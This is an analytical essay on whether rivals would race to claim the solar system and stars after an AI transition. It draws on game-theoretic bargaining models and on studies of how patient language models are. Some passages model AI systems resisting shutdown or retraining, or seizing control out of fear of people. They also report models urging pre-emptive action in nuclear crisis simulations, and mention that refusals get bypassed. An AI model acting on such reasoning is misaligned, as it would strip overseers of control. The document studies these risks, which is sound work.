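Security can motivate actors to race even if they don't care about the far future. A government might be content with a billionth of the Sun's light until it learned that a rival was about to take the rest. The amount it needs for safety depends on how much its rival has, so no fixed amount is enough. If industry doubled every year, the threat could become serious within 20 or 30 years, soon enough to matter even at a 3% discount rate. Other stars pose a weaker threat, since a rival would first have to build an industry there, and an attack from even the nearest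 would take more than four years to arrive.

### Governments, companies and funds

Elected leaders usually face voters every four or five years, but they can start projects that outlast their time in office. John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, and it took place in 1969 under Richard Nixon. Competition with the Soviet Union sustained the programme better than any concern for the distant future could have. An elected government would probably join a race for the solar system for similar reasons. It might send a probe to another star for science or prestige, but voters would be unlikely to accept large sacrifices to claim galaxies.

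An autocrat may plan further ahead, especially one who wants a dynasty or ideology to survive. But the risk of losing power has the same effect as impatience. If a ruler has a 3% chance of being overthrown each year, and values only what happens under his own rule, he should discount the future at 3% a year even if he is otherwise perfectly patient. AI could lower that risk by making coups and uprisings harder. If the risk fell to 0.1% a year, a reward 1,000 years away would keep 37% of its value, compared with one part in ten trillion at 3%. Longer human lives would also give rulers more reason to value distant rewards.

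Companies' investors expect a return. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit 44 years away is worth only about 1% of its face value today. A company could still expand through the solar system if each step paid for itself through sales of metals or power. Probes to other stars offer no such income. An industrial explosion would make them even less attractive, because money put into factories that double yearly would earn 100% a year. A founder with full control could ignore these calculations and pursue a private vision.

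Of all institutions, long-lived funds come closest to being patient. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with instructions that covered 200 years, and the two funds together held about $6.5 million when the period ended. They grew by roughly 3% a year, which shows that a purpose can survive for centuries under stable laws. But a fund depends on courts to protect its property, so in a contest that no court could settle, it would need a state or company to claim territory for it.

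### How patient are today's AI systems?

An AI that worked faithfully for a government or company would adopt that employer's goals and time preference. An AI pursuing its own goals might be far more patient than any person, since it need not age or die. Researchers have begun to test how language models weigh the present against the future, mostly with small sums of money.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested how 16 models would choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It posed each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them. The annual interest rate that best fitted a model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent, and giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference. If the models applied these rates to a reward 44 years away, it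 would keep between 0.7% and 19% of its value.

These rates may be a poor measure of the models' patience. Someone who can earn 5% on savings should take $100 now over $104 next year, however patient they are. The models were also choosing for someone else, and when the prompt specified the user's interest rate, nearly all of them followed it with at least 94% accuracy. So the rates may reflect only the models' estimates of what is sensible for an ordinary person with a bank account.

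*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, under which a reward t years away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, and more capable models generally fitted such a curve better. The curve flattens over time, so with k at 3% a year, a reward 1,000 years away would keep about 3% of its value, and one 200,000 years away would keep about 0.02%. An AI with such preferences, and a goal it could further with ever more resources, would care a great deal about distant galaxies. But the experiment covered only five years, so it doesn't show that the curve continues for millennia. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

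Such preferences can be unstable in smaller models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire and found discount rates one-eighth to one-third of people's. At the typical human rate, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days of waiting, while at the models' rates this takes more than 200 days. Telling the models to reason step by step made a four-billion-parameter model less patient and an eight-billion-parameter model more patient.

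Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The main model they studied still chose the larger sum about half the time, and only leading commercial models got at least 95% of these questions right. Adjusting the main model's internal activity raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, so a developer might be able to choose an AI's time preference.

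Other tests point to the same instability. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred patience from the job offers that models accepted or refused in a simulated search, and found these preferences more fragile than the models' preferences about dividing money. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

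A questionnaire may also fail to predict what a model does once it faces a rival. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers to 15 sets of standard choices with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The models valued a partner's gains about as much as their own in the standard choices but gave them almost no weight in the games. Behaviour in one game did help predict behaviour in the others. The comparison did not cover time preference, but it suggests researchers would learn more about a land grab from simulated contests over territory than from questions about money.

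*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested the preferences of 20 models by making them carry out whichever tasks they chose. The models shared many preferences, some of which their training does not easily explain. But choosing between office tasks is very different from pursuing a goal for decades. An autonomous agent's aims may come from later training on long projects, or from instructions, and need not match the habits these tests measure.

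*Utility Engineering* also found that more capable models disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power more than less capable models did, but that models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power regardless of capability. This is only partly reassuring, because taking an uninhabited asteroid coerces nobody at the time, even if it leaves others much weaker later.

Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* reports Ivliev's argument that a rational advanced AI would have little interest in territory, rejecting conquest and prestige as motives and expanding mainly to avoid having everything in one place. But being rational only means pursuing one's goals effectively, so a rational AI whose goal was to have as much computing power as possible could still want every star.

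### Would patient actors come to own more?

Even if most actors begin with little interest in distant resources, those that save and expand could gradually come to own most of what there is. Suppose two actors earn the same return, but one spends a share s₁ of its wealth each year and the other spends a smaller share s₂. After t years, the thriftier one's wealth has grown relative to the other's by a factor of

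e^((s₁ − s₂)t)

In a standard economic model, an actor whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its spending spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. If one actor has a discount rate of 0.1% and another has a rate of 3%, the first actor's wealth grows relative to the second's by a factor of 1.3 in ten years, 18 in a century and about four trillion in 1,000 years. An AI transition that lasted a decade or two would therefore leave wealth mostly with those who started with it. Patient actors would gain a much larger share over the centuries that followed, provided that no one taxed or seized their savings.

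An evolutionary argument supports a similar conclusion. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should lead a parent to value a benefit to the child one generation later about half as much as a benefit to itself now. With generations of 30 years, that gives a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. An AI that makes exact copies of itself has no such reason to discount. If many AI lineages competed for long enough, the ones that gave up present benefits for more copies later should become more common. This assumes that copies inherit the goals of the AI they were copied from and that nobody stops the competition.

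### The Locusts and the Eudaimonians

Selection could also favour actors who want only to expand. In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One, the Locusts, cares only about spreading as fast as possible, while the other, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the universe with people living rich, happy lives. If the Locusts had a large advantage, they might take nearly everything.

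Shulman argued that actors who wanted only to expand would have a tiny advantage over the Eudaimonians, who could expand almost as fast by putting off their other projects until they had reached the furthest accessible galaxies. The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions about what to do at the end, but any probe able to build an industry must already carry a huge amount of technical knowledge. A few more instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion, which would put it less than four days behind after ten billion light-years.

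If every flight were perfectly predictable, a four-day gap would be enough to lose every contested galaxy. Shulman therefore relied on chance differences between flights, such as collisions and the uneven spacing of stars, to outweigh such a small gap. The expansion of the universe also helps the Eudaimonians, because the contest ends when the remaining galaxies are out of reach. In infinite space, any difference in speed would eventually decide the whole contest.

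Hanson's model of the frontier suggests that settlers' values would change as the fastest lineages pulled ahead. Shulman replied that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so goals need not drift as genes do. He also thought the Eudaimonians would have less and less reason to burn resources for speed, since faster probes would have nowhere left to go once the last reachable galaxies were settled.

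The argument works only for a civilisation that can wait billions of years for its reward and trust its probes to keep following their instructions. A welfare-minded civilisation that wanted happy lives soon would stop to create them and fall behind. The argument also assumes that settlers can defend what they reach with few resources. Otherwise, the Eudaimonians might have to use their resources for weapons instead of happy lives.

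### Can goodness compete?

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers that people often confuse (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). In the first, rivals waste resources on a race that they would all prefer to avoid, and he is optimistic that they could agree to stop. In the second, some value systems are better at competing than others, and an agreement may not help.

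Shulman's argument is a case of what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them. They could also agree not to destroy the resources they both want. A locust would refuse, since it values burning resources for its own sake. In Carlsmith's example, it might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

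The speed of light limits how often that example could arise, because a probe already travelling at 99% of it can shorten its trip by at most 1%. The locusts would have a greater advantage while probes were still slow, or in a war where extra resources could be turned into more weapons.

Carlsmith gives other reasons why good values might lose. Agents that hold them may refuse to lie or steal, spend resources to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to consider whether a plan would cause suffering. He thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. But he also fears those limits, because an authority strong enough to enforce them could become tyrannical or prevent further progress.

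One audience member objected that a failure of strategy-stealing could just as easily hurt bad values. Carlsmith conceded that he had chosen the rival values to make the problem hard. An actual search for competitive strategies might never produce a pure locust. Another listener suggested that AI would develop through markets, which reward whatever people want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people with money, who may not have good values.

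A reader of the transcript thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and so leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. But the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge an attack, so defending them would require far more resources. Two readers also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could cause it, even an actor that owned most of the galaxy would be vulnerable.

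There are also reasons to doubt that competition is so hostile to goodness. Carlsmith acknowledges that even locusts would need intelligence and technology, and that consciousness might come with them. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values evolved through competition for scarce resources. That makes it more plausible that competition could produce something worthwhile again. But human values evolved among animals that lived in groups and had to raise their young, and self-copying machines might do neither.

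Another reader comments that a race to launch probes could put people who want to think carefully at a disadvantage, even if no one has locust-like values. If they delayed only the launch while they thought, they would lose little among distant stars, but they could lose a great deal if they also paused construction.

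## Why might rivals race even if all would prefer to share?

Patient actors have no reason to hurry unless they expect someone else to claim space first. Rivals who would all accept a peaceful division of space may still race if each would gain by being the only one to start, or if none can make a promise that the others believe.

### Launch or wait

Suppose two equal powers can each launch a self-expanding industry in space now, or wait while they negotiate. If both wait, they divide the solar system equally. A power that launches in haste loses 10% of the prize to waste and defences. If only one launches, the other notices and follows, so the first launcher's lead L is the time its rival takes to respond. If industry doubles every D, the first launcher gets a share of R/(1 + R), where R = 2^(L/D), as in the earlier calculation.

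If the second launcher took two doublings to respond, the first would end up with 80% and the second with 20%, before subtracting the losses from haste. The table lists A's result first and B's second, as percentages of the prize.

| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches | 40, 40 | 70, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 70 | 50, 50 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which means each side does better by launching whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither launched. A gets 70 instead of 50 by launching if B waits, and 40 instead of 10 if B launches. B faces the same choice, so both launch and get 40 each instead of the 50 each they would get by waiting.

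A quicker response would reduce the advantage of launching first. If industry doubled every year and the second power could follow within three and a half months, the first launcher would get only a 55% share before costs.

| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches | 40, 40 | 45, 35 |
| A waits | 35, 45 | 50, 50 |

This version is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Waiting is now best if the other side waits (50 against 45), so an agreement to wait can hold without enforcement. But launching is still best if the other side launches (40 against 35). With these numbers, each side should wait only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to wait. If both could respond within a month, 14% would be enough.

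Launching alone beats an equal split only if the first launcher can expect more than 60% of the prize, so its rival must take longer than about 0.58 doubling times to respond. That is 21 months for an industry that doubles every three years, seven months for one that doubles yearly, and 18 days for one that doubles monthly. The response time includes working out what the launch is for, deciding what to do and getting machines to work, so a good telescope can shorten only part of it. The stag hunt also depends on haste having a drawback, because without one even the slightest lead would make launching alone worthwhile.

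In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon calls it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to coordinate if, as in a stag hunt, coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. Talk may help less than he suggests. Even a power that meant to launch would want its rival to wait, because its own payoff would then be 45 instead of 40. It would therefore promise to wait whether or not it meant to.

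In a prisoner's dilemma, people often cooperate because they expect to meet again and can punish a cheat next time. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this can fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. Similarly, a power left with a tenth of the solar system would survive, but it might be too weak to punish anyone.

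Fearon also concludes that no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. If we treat shares as chances, the first-strike advantage in the first table is 60 points and the combined costs are 20. No split would be stable there, because each power would need at least 70% to stay put. In the second table the first-strike advantage is only 10 points, so an equal split is stable.

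He thinks such a large advantage is rare in practice. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. An industry that copies itself might be an exception, because its advantage would be new and would grow for as long as the other side hesitated.

### Why a promise may not hold

Fighting wastes resources, so some division is always better for both sides than a fight. Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each side has an interest in hiding or exaggerating what it knows about its own strength. Another is the commitment problem. Even if no one is mistaken about anything, a deal that all sides prefer can fail because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

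*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two powers are equally strong today, but one will soon have a 90% chance of winning a fight between them. Each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. If the weakening power fights now, it has an even chance of taking everything, so it can expect 40% of the prize after losses. If it waits, the rising power could expect 80% from a fight and would accept no less in a bargain, leaving its rival with at most 20%.

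The rival therefore acts now, and each power expects to get 40%. A binding equal split would have given each 50%. The rising power can offer that split, but both know it will have a reason to demand more once it is stronger.

Powell's general condition for a bargain to fail is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising power and its rival could each secure by fighting, B is the total value of what they are dividing, and δ is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with one now. The left side is the shift in power over one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what both sides together save by not fighting. In the example, with almost no discounting, the rising power's prospects improve by 40 points (from 40 to 80), while the surplus is only 20 (100 minus 40 minus 40).

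The bargain could hold if the shift were smaller. If the rising power's chance of winning rose only to 70%, it could expect 60% of the prize from a fight, leaving up to 40% for its rival. The bargain is also more likely to hold if the shift is slower, because the rising power can hand over more along the way, while its rival can still punish it for stopping. A slower shift helps less when the prize is the solar system, because almost all the value comes after the shift, leaving little to hand over early.

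The 20% figure is also generous to the rival. In Fearon's model, the rising power makes the demands and keeps the whole surplus. The rival would then get only its expected payoff from a fight it was 90% likely to lose, which is zero after subtracting the damage from fighting.

Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Germany's leaders took great risks in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced the promise after its army had grown. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the war, and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that such motives are rarely enough on their own.

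A concession can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland. Finland refused, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed. Powell finds that such bargaining breaks down only when a single transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's chance of winning a war, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In his version of the model, if a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points for bargaining to break down.

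Rivals dividing the Sun's light could exchange collectors a few at a time, so no single transfer would need to shift the balance of power much. Control of launches from Earth, or of the orbits closest to the Sun, might be harder to divide gradually, because handing it over could give one side a large advantage all at once.

Powell also describes a reason to fight that applies even if power never shifts. Guarding a peaceful division takes resources every year, and a war might end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if defence uses a larger share of their resources than fighting would destroy. If two such states had to spend 30% of their combined resources for ever on guarding their parts of the solar system,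 at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 20%.

### What the AI transition adds

The AI transition could shift power much faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the example, the bargain fails once the rising power's chance of winning passes 70%. If each side's chance matches its share of industry, the rising power reaches that point with a lead of 1.2 doublings. That lead is about 15 months if industry doubles every year, but only about five weeks if it doubles every month. A 90% chance takes a lead of 3.2 doublings, or a little over three months at the faster rate.

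A ban on weapons would do little to prevent this shift, because industrial capacity is hard to distinguish from military power. Robots that build solar collectors could also build missiles, and a laser that pushes probes could burn a rival's equipment. According to Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, a government would likely intervene against a company that was rapidly expanding its own self-replicating factories, because the company's industrial strength "could be converted into military power".

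Space claims also give the laggard less reason to wait. A country that expects to catch up in a few years can tolerate being weak until then, but if the leader will have claimed most of the solar system by that time, the laggard has to act before the claims are in place.

The laggard might act by sabotaging data centres, blocking launches or destroying the leader's first factories in space. It might expect to lose less from attacking machines without killing anyone than from a war on Earth, which would make it more likely to act. If each side lost 5% of the prize by fighting instead of 10%, the laggard would expect 45% from acting now and at most 15% later.

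The leader also has a reason to hurry, because it is most vulnerable while it is still rising. It would get 40% if its rival acted in time and at least 80% if it did not. It would therefore rather press on than accept an equal split, unless it thought its rival was at least 75% likely to act. A leader that underestimates its rival's resolve may reject a deal it would otherwise have accepted. The leader's vulnerability while rising also makes secrecy appealing, but a rival that suspects a hidden programme has more reason to strike early.

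*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, explains why the two sides may misjudge each other. Satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but not which algorithms run in them or what the resulting AI can do. More openness would usually make a bargain easier, but it could also alarm a country more by revealing how far ahead its rival was. The essay estimates, without using a model, that if only one country developed superintelligent AI, it would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

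There are good reasons to doubt that a laggard would start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss the danger as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence. It adds that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A laggard may therefore do nothing for years and then suddenly feel that it has very little time to act.

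Whether rivals can reach a bargain depends heavily on how much they would lose in a war. In the example, if fighting did each side harm worth more than 20% of the prize, the rising power could leave its rival more than the rival would get by fighting. A nuclear war would destroy nearly everything an ordinary government cares about, so such a government might well prefer a bad bargain. But an actor that valued galaxies in proportion to their number could see the destruction of cities as a tiny part of the total. Powell points out a similar effect in Fearon's model, where the harm from war is fixed while the benefits continue forever, so for a very patient state the harm is almost negligible by comparison.

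AI systems that advise governments could make the problem worse if they favour acting early. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested language models as leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and found that models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted in every game about such a shift. But the scenario given to at least one model included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been following a strong hint.

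### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may find it easiest to agree on shares while each still thinks it could lose. The faster additional resources lose value for an actor, the more willing it would be to give up a chance of everything for the guaranteed 20% that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

If value rises in proportion to the amount, any chance of winning above 20% makes the gamble worthwhile. If value rises with the square root, the actor needs a chance of about 45%. If it rises with the logarithm, and a loser keeps today's energy supply while the winner gets the Sun's whole output, the actor needs about 95%.

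Some actors might settle for very little. With a 20% chance of winning, the logarithmic actor would accept a guaranteed supply of about 460 times the power humanity generates now, or one part in 44 billion of the Sun's output. The winner would give up almost nothing. But the calculation assumes the actor doesn't care what its rival does with the rest, which would matter a great deal to a government worried about its security.

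Even actors with proportional values have some reason to agree to share if a race is wasteful. If racing used up a tenth of the prize, a 20% chance of winning would be worth 18% of the original prize, so a guaranteed 20% share would be better. Powell similarly argues that states that enjoy taking risks could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting. The loser would still have to accept the result.

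Disagreement about the odds could prevent a deal. Suppose each of two rivals thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. If both value resources in proportion to the amount they get, each will want at least 54% of the prize, even if a tenth of it would be wasted in a race, and no division can give both that much. If the value they place on resources instead grows with the square root of the amount, each would settle for 36%, even with no waste. An early deal therefore works best between actors who want some space resources but care much less about having all of them.

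Rivals can agree on terms more easily when they don't know who will win, but that uncertainty doesn't make the winner keep to the terms later. In the example, a rising power that had signed an equal split would gain 30 points by breaking it and fighting. The parties would therefore have to put a binding arrangement in place while each could still hold the other to it.

One approach draws on Fearon's account of "compensation" in older European politics. A state that gained territory was sometimes expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. Similarly, a leader in space could give its rival working factories and the AI to run them. If this made their industries equal and both then grew at the same rate, they would stay equal. The leader would lose its advantage, but its rival would no longer have to rely on the leader's promise.

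### What would make a promise believable?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper concerns national security on Earth, but a leader in space would face the same difficulties. Its actions today show only how it behaves while others can still resist it. Its aims might also change as it gains power or as new people take office.

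Spending money to demonstrate good intentions would prove little, because a country that planned to break its word would spend it too. That country would gain even more than an honest one from avoiding an attack in the meantime. Breaking a public promise would damage a country's reputation, but a country that could dominate everyone else might stop caring about that.

Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a country would lose if it broke the agreement. For example, a country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so the host country could destroy them after a violation. In the shifting-power example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 30% of the prize. Nobody owns anything that valuable before the solar system is developed, so rivals would have to add to the deposit as they expanded. Each might have to build some of its collectors where the other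 could reach them.

A promise need not be completely believable to prevent an attack. If the laggard would get 40% by attacking now, and by waiting would get 50% when the leader keeps its word and 20% when it doesn't, then waiting is better as long as the laggard thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. The laggard may also doubt that the leader will become strong enough to dominate. Patell and Guest think such doubts make reassurance much easier to achieve than if everyone were sure the leader would win.

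AI could help rivals check each other's behaviour by analysing satellite images, tracking shipments and inspecting factories around the clock. In the launch-or-wait game, better monitoring could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it let rivals respond quickly enough. With monthly doublings, inspectors, governments and engineers would have a total of 18 days to respond. Machines could respond automatically, but a false alarm might then start the race.

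Checking what an AI system will do is harder than counting rockets. Patell and Guest say a rival would have to be confident that the AI systems it knew about would not help to dominate it, and that no powerful system was hidden elsewhere. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking most of the leader's computing hardware. The leader may also refuse detailed inspections because its rival could learn from them how to build better AI.

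A leader could go further and build AI systems that refused to help break the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests this, along with lie detectors that could show whether leaders intend to keep the agreements they sign. But AI systems help design their successors, so the refusal would have to survive many generations. Patell and Guest describe a chain in which each system refuses to help build a successor that won't keep the same commitment.

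Such a chain would be believable only if inspectors could examine the training of each generation, confirm that the system in use was the one they had examined, and find no way around its refusals. Developers cannot yet meet these conditions. Users regularly get models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove many of its refusals.

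Even an honest AI could design a factory that people later used to make weapons. A refusal broad enough to rule that out might also prevent useful research. Making the commitment unalterable would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake in it. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could make malicious principles permanent.

It may be easier to restrict a machine than to guarantee a government's intentions. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals, not the state that owns the weapons. Response-only weapons could protect each side's collectors without threatening the other's, provided inspectors could verify the restriction and the owner could not remove it.

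### Why threats may fail over distant stars

Threats of retaliation can support an agreement to share resources near Earth. A country that seized more than its share of the Sun's light would still have cities, factories and trade that others could attack or cut off. The threat weakens as the country moves more of what it values into space, and it fails if the country can disarm its rivals first.

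Retaliation would be slower and less useful at other stars. If settlers at Proxima Centauri broke an agreement, the news would take 4.2 years to reach the Sun, and a force sent in response would need at least another 4.2 years to arrive. In those 8.4 years, an industry that doubled yearly could grow about 340-fold. At a star 100 light-years away, the response would take at least 200 years, and a government that discounted the future at 3% a year would see almost no point in paying for it.

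A rival could instead threaten to punish the sender at home. But punishment could not bring back a probe that was already out of reach, and it might start a ruinous war, so the sender may doubt that the rival would carry out the threat. Automatic retaliation would be more convincing, but a faulty sensor could trigger it and destroy both sides. It would also fail to deter a group that cared mainly about distant galaxies and was willing to lose its home to get them.

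The best time to stop such a launch is before it happens, while the launcher and its power supply are still within reach. An agreement about the stars would therefore depend much more on monitoring around the Sun than on promises to chase violators later.

### Bargains between people and AI systems

The rivalry could also be between people and AI systems with their own goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model each side as choosing whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. For an AI, it includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. The numbers are illustrative, and people's result is listed first.

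| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 from peace but can do better by attacking first, so both attack and get 1,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law encourages this outcome. A company owns its AI and has good reason to replace it if its goals differ from the company's, and the AI has good reason to resist. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, since it already expects people to shut it down.

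The model covers AI systems of roughly human ability, because weaker ones could not resist and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear. It also assumes that attacking is better than defending, and it treats all people as one player and all AIs as another.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting. But if the reward for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, this arrangement no longer works. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. People might also withdraw the right later, so the AIs would have little reason to trust it.

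Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A court could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victim would not be around to sue. It could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of more gives both a reason to keep the peace.

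With the numbers in the table, future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side for peace to be a better choice than a surprise attack. Trade worth that much would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual attack would still be possible, because a side that expected an attack would do better to fight back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) starts from a game of that kind, with one peaceful outcome and one violent one. An AI in that model has more reason to seize control if it expects people to strike first, so fear on either side could lead to the violent outcome.

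Space could make such a bargain easier at first. A young industry on the Moon would need chips from Earth, and people would want the energy and materials it produced. An AI that could own an asteroid might also have less reason to fight over land on Earth. But an AI that reinvested nearly everything could eventually own most of the solar system without breaking any contract, and people who foresaw this might refuse to grant it property rights.

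Trade would also become less valuable to the AI once its industry could make its own chips. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI better than people at every task might still pay them for some work, because its own time would be more valuable on other tasks. This argument holds while computing power is scarce, but it is less convincing for an industry that can build another robot for less than it costs to keep a person alive on an asteroid. The AI would then be growing stronger just as people had less to offer it, and Powell's condition suggests that people might act before reaching that point.

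## Does the outcome depend on one power or many emerging from the AI transition?

The outcome depends on more than the number of powers that emerge. A single dominant power would have no rival to outrun, but rivals may first race on Earth to become that power, and the winner may lose control of its colonies once they are light-years away. Several powers may hold back from racing for space if none can gain much by moving first, or if the rest would stop anyone who tried.

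### Five situations compared

The table compares five ways the AI transition could distribute power. Its entries are rough judgements based on simple models of growth and bargaining.

| Who holds power | Motive to hurry | Ability to agree | Ability to enforce | Danger if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor | Low afterwards, very high beforehand | No equal to bargain with | High near the Sun, low at other stars | A lasting tyranny or mistake |
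| Two great powers | High if either could get far ahead | Fairly good | Weak once one pulls ahead | War, or rule by the winner |
| Many states | High for anyone who could start unnoticed | Poor | Strong if most act together | A general scramble |
| Competing firms under a state | High for early profits, low for distant stars | Good, through contracts | Strong while the state outweighs the firms | A firm outgrows its government |
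| Many AI systems with differing goals | Very high for some | Unknown | Unknown | People lose their share |

A deal between two great powers is the easiest to negotiate, since only two governments have to consent and each can concentrate on watching the other. Enforcing it is harder, because if one power starts claiming space early, it soon becomes the stronger and its rival has to confront it alone.

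If ten equal powers instead agree to wait and one secretly gets two doublings ahead, it would end up with 31% of the solar system, about three times an equal share. Against a single rival, the same lead would bring 80%, or 1.6 times an equal share. A larger group is also more likely to include one that cheats. If each power independently has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 90% with two powers and 60% with ten.

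Ten powers could nevertheless enforce a deal better than two. A power that broke the deal would have to grow ninefold to match the other nine combined. That takes 3.2 doublings, or a little over three years if its industry doubles yearly. If it doubles monthly, the nine would have only about three months to respond. Each of the nine might also hope that the others would do the enforcing, and the violator could offer some of them a share of the space it claimed in return for not acting.

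Small groups sometimes police themselves. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside police. But a boat in the wrong place is easy to see, and no fisher could grow strong enough to ignore all the others, whereas a power with self-copying factories might do so within a few years.

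Firms under a state are at first bound by courts and contracts, and their government can refuse them permission to launch. These limits hold only while the government is stronger than the firms. A company with a thousandth of its government's industrial capacity would catch up in about 11 months if its capacity doubled every month and the government's doubled every year. Davidson expects governments to intervene against such a company, but a government that feared a foreign rival might help the company instead.

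The outcome is hardest to judge when AI systems have different goals. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AIs controlled by companies, armies or governments might never expand into space, because the people in charge might oppose expansion or have no mandate for it. A hostile AI would have no such limits, so the other AIs' restraint would not protect them. A commenter on the post thought an AI on Earth could easily wreck a large structure in space at first, but that the energy of a Dyson swarm might later reverse the advantage.

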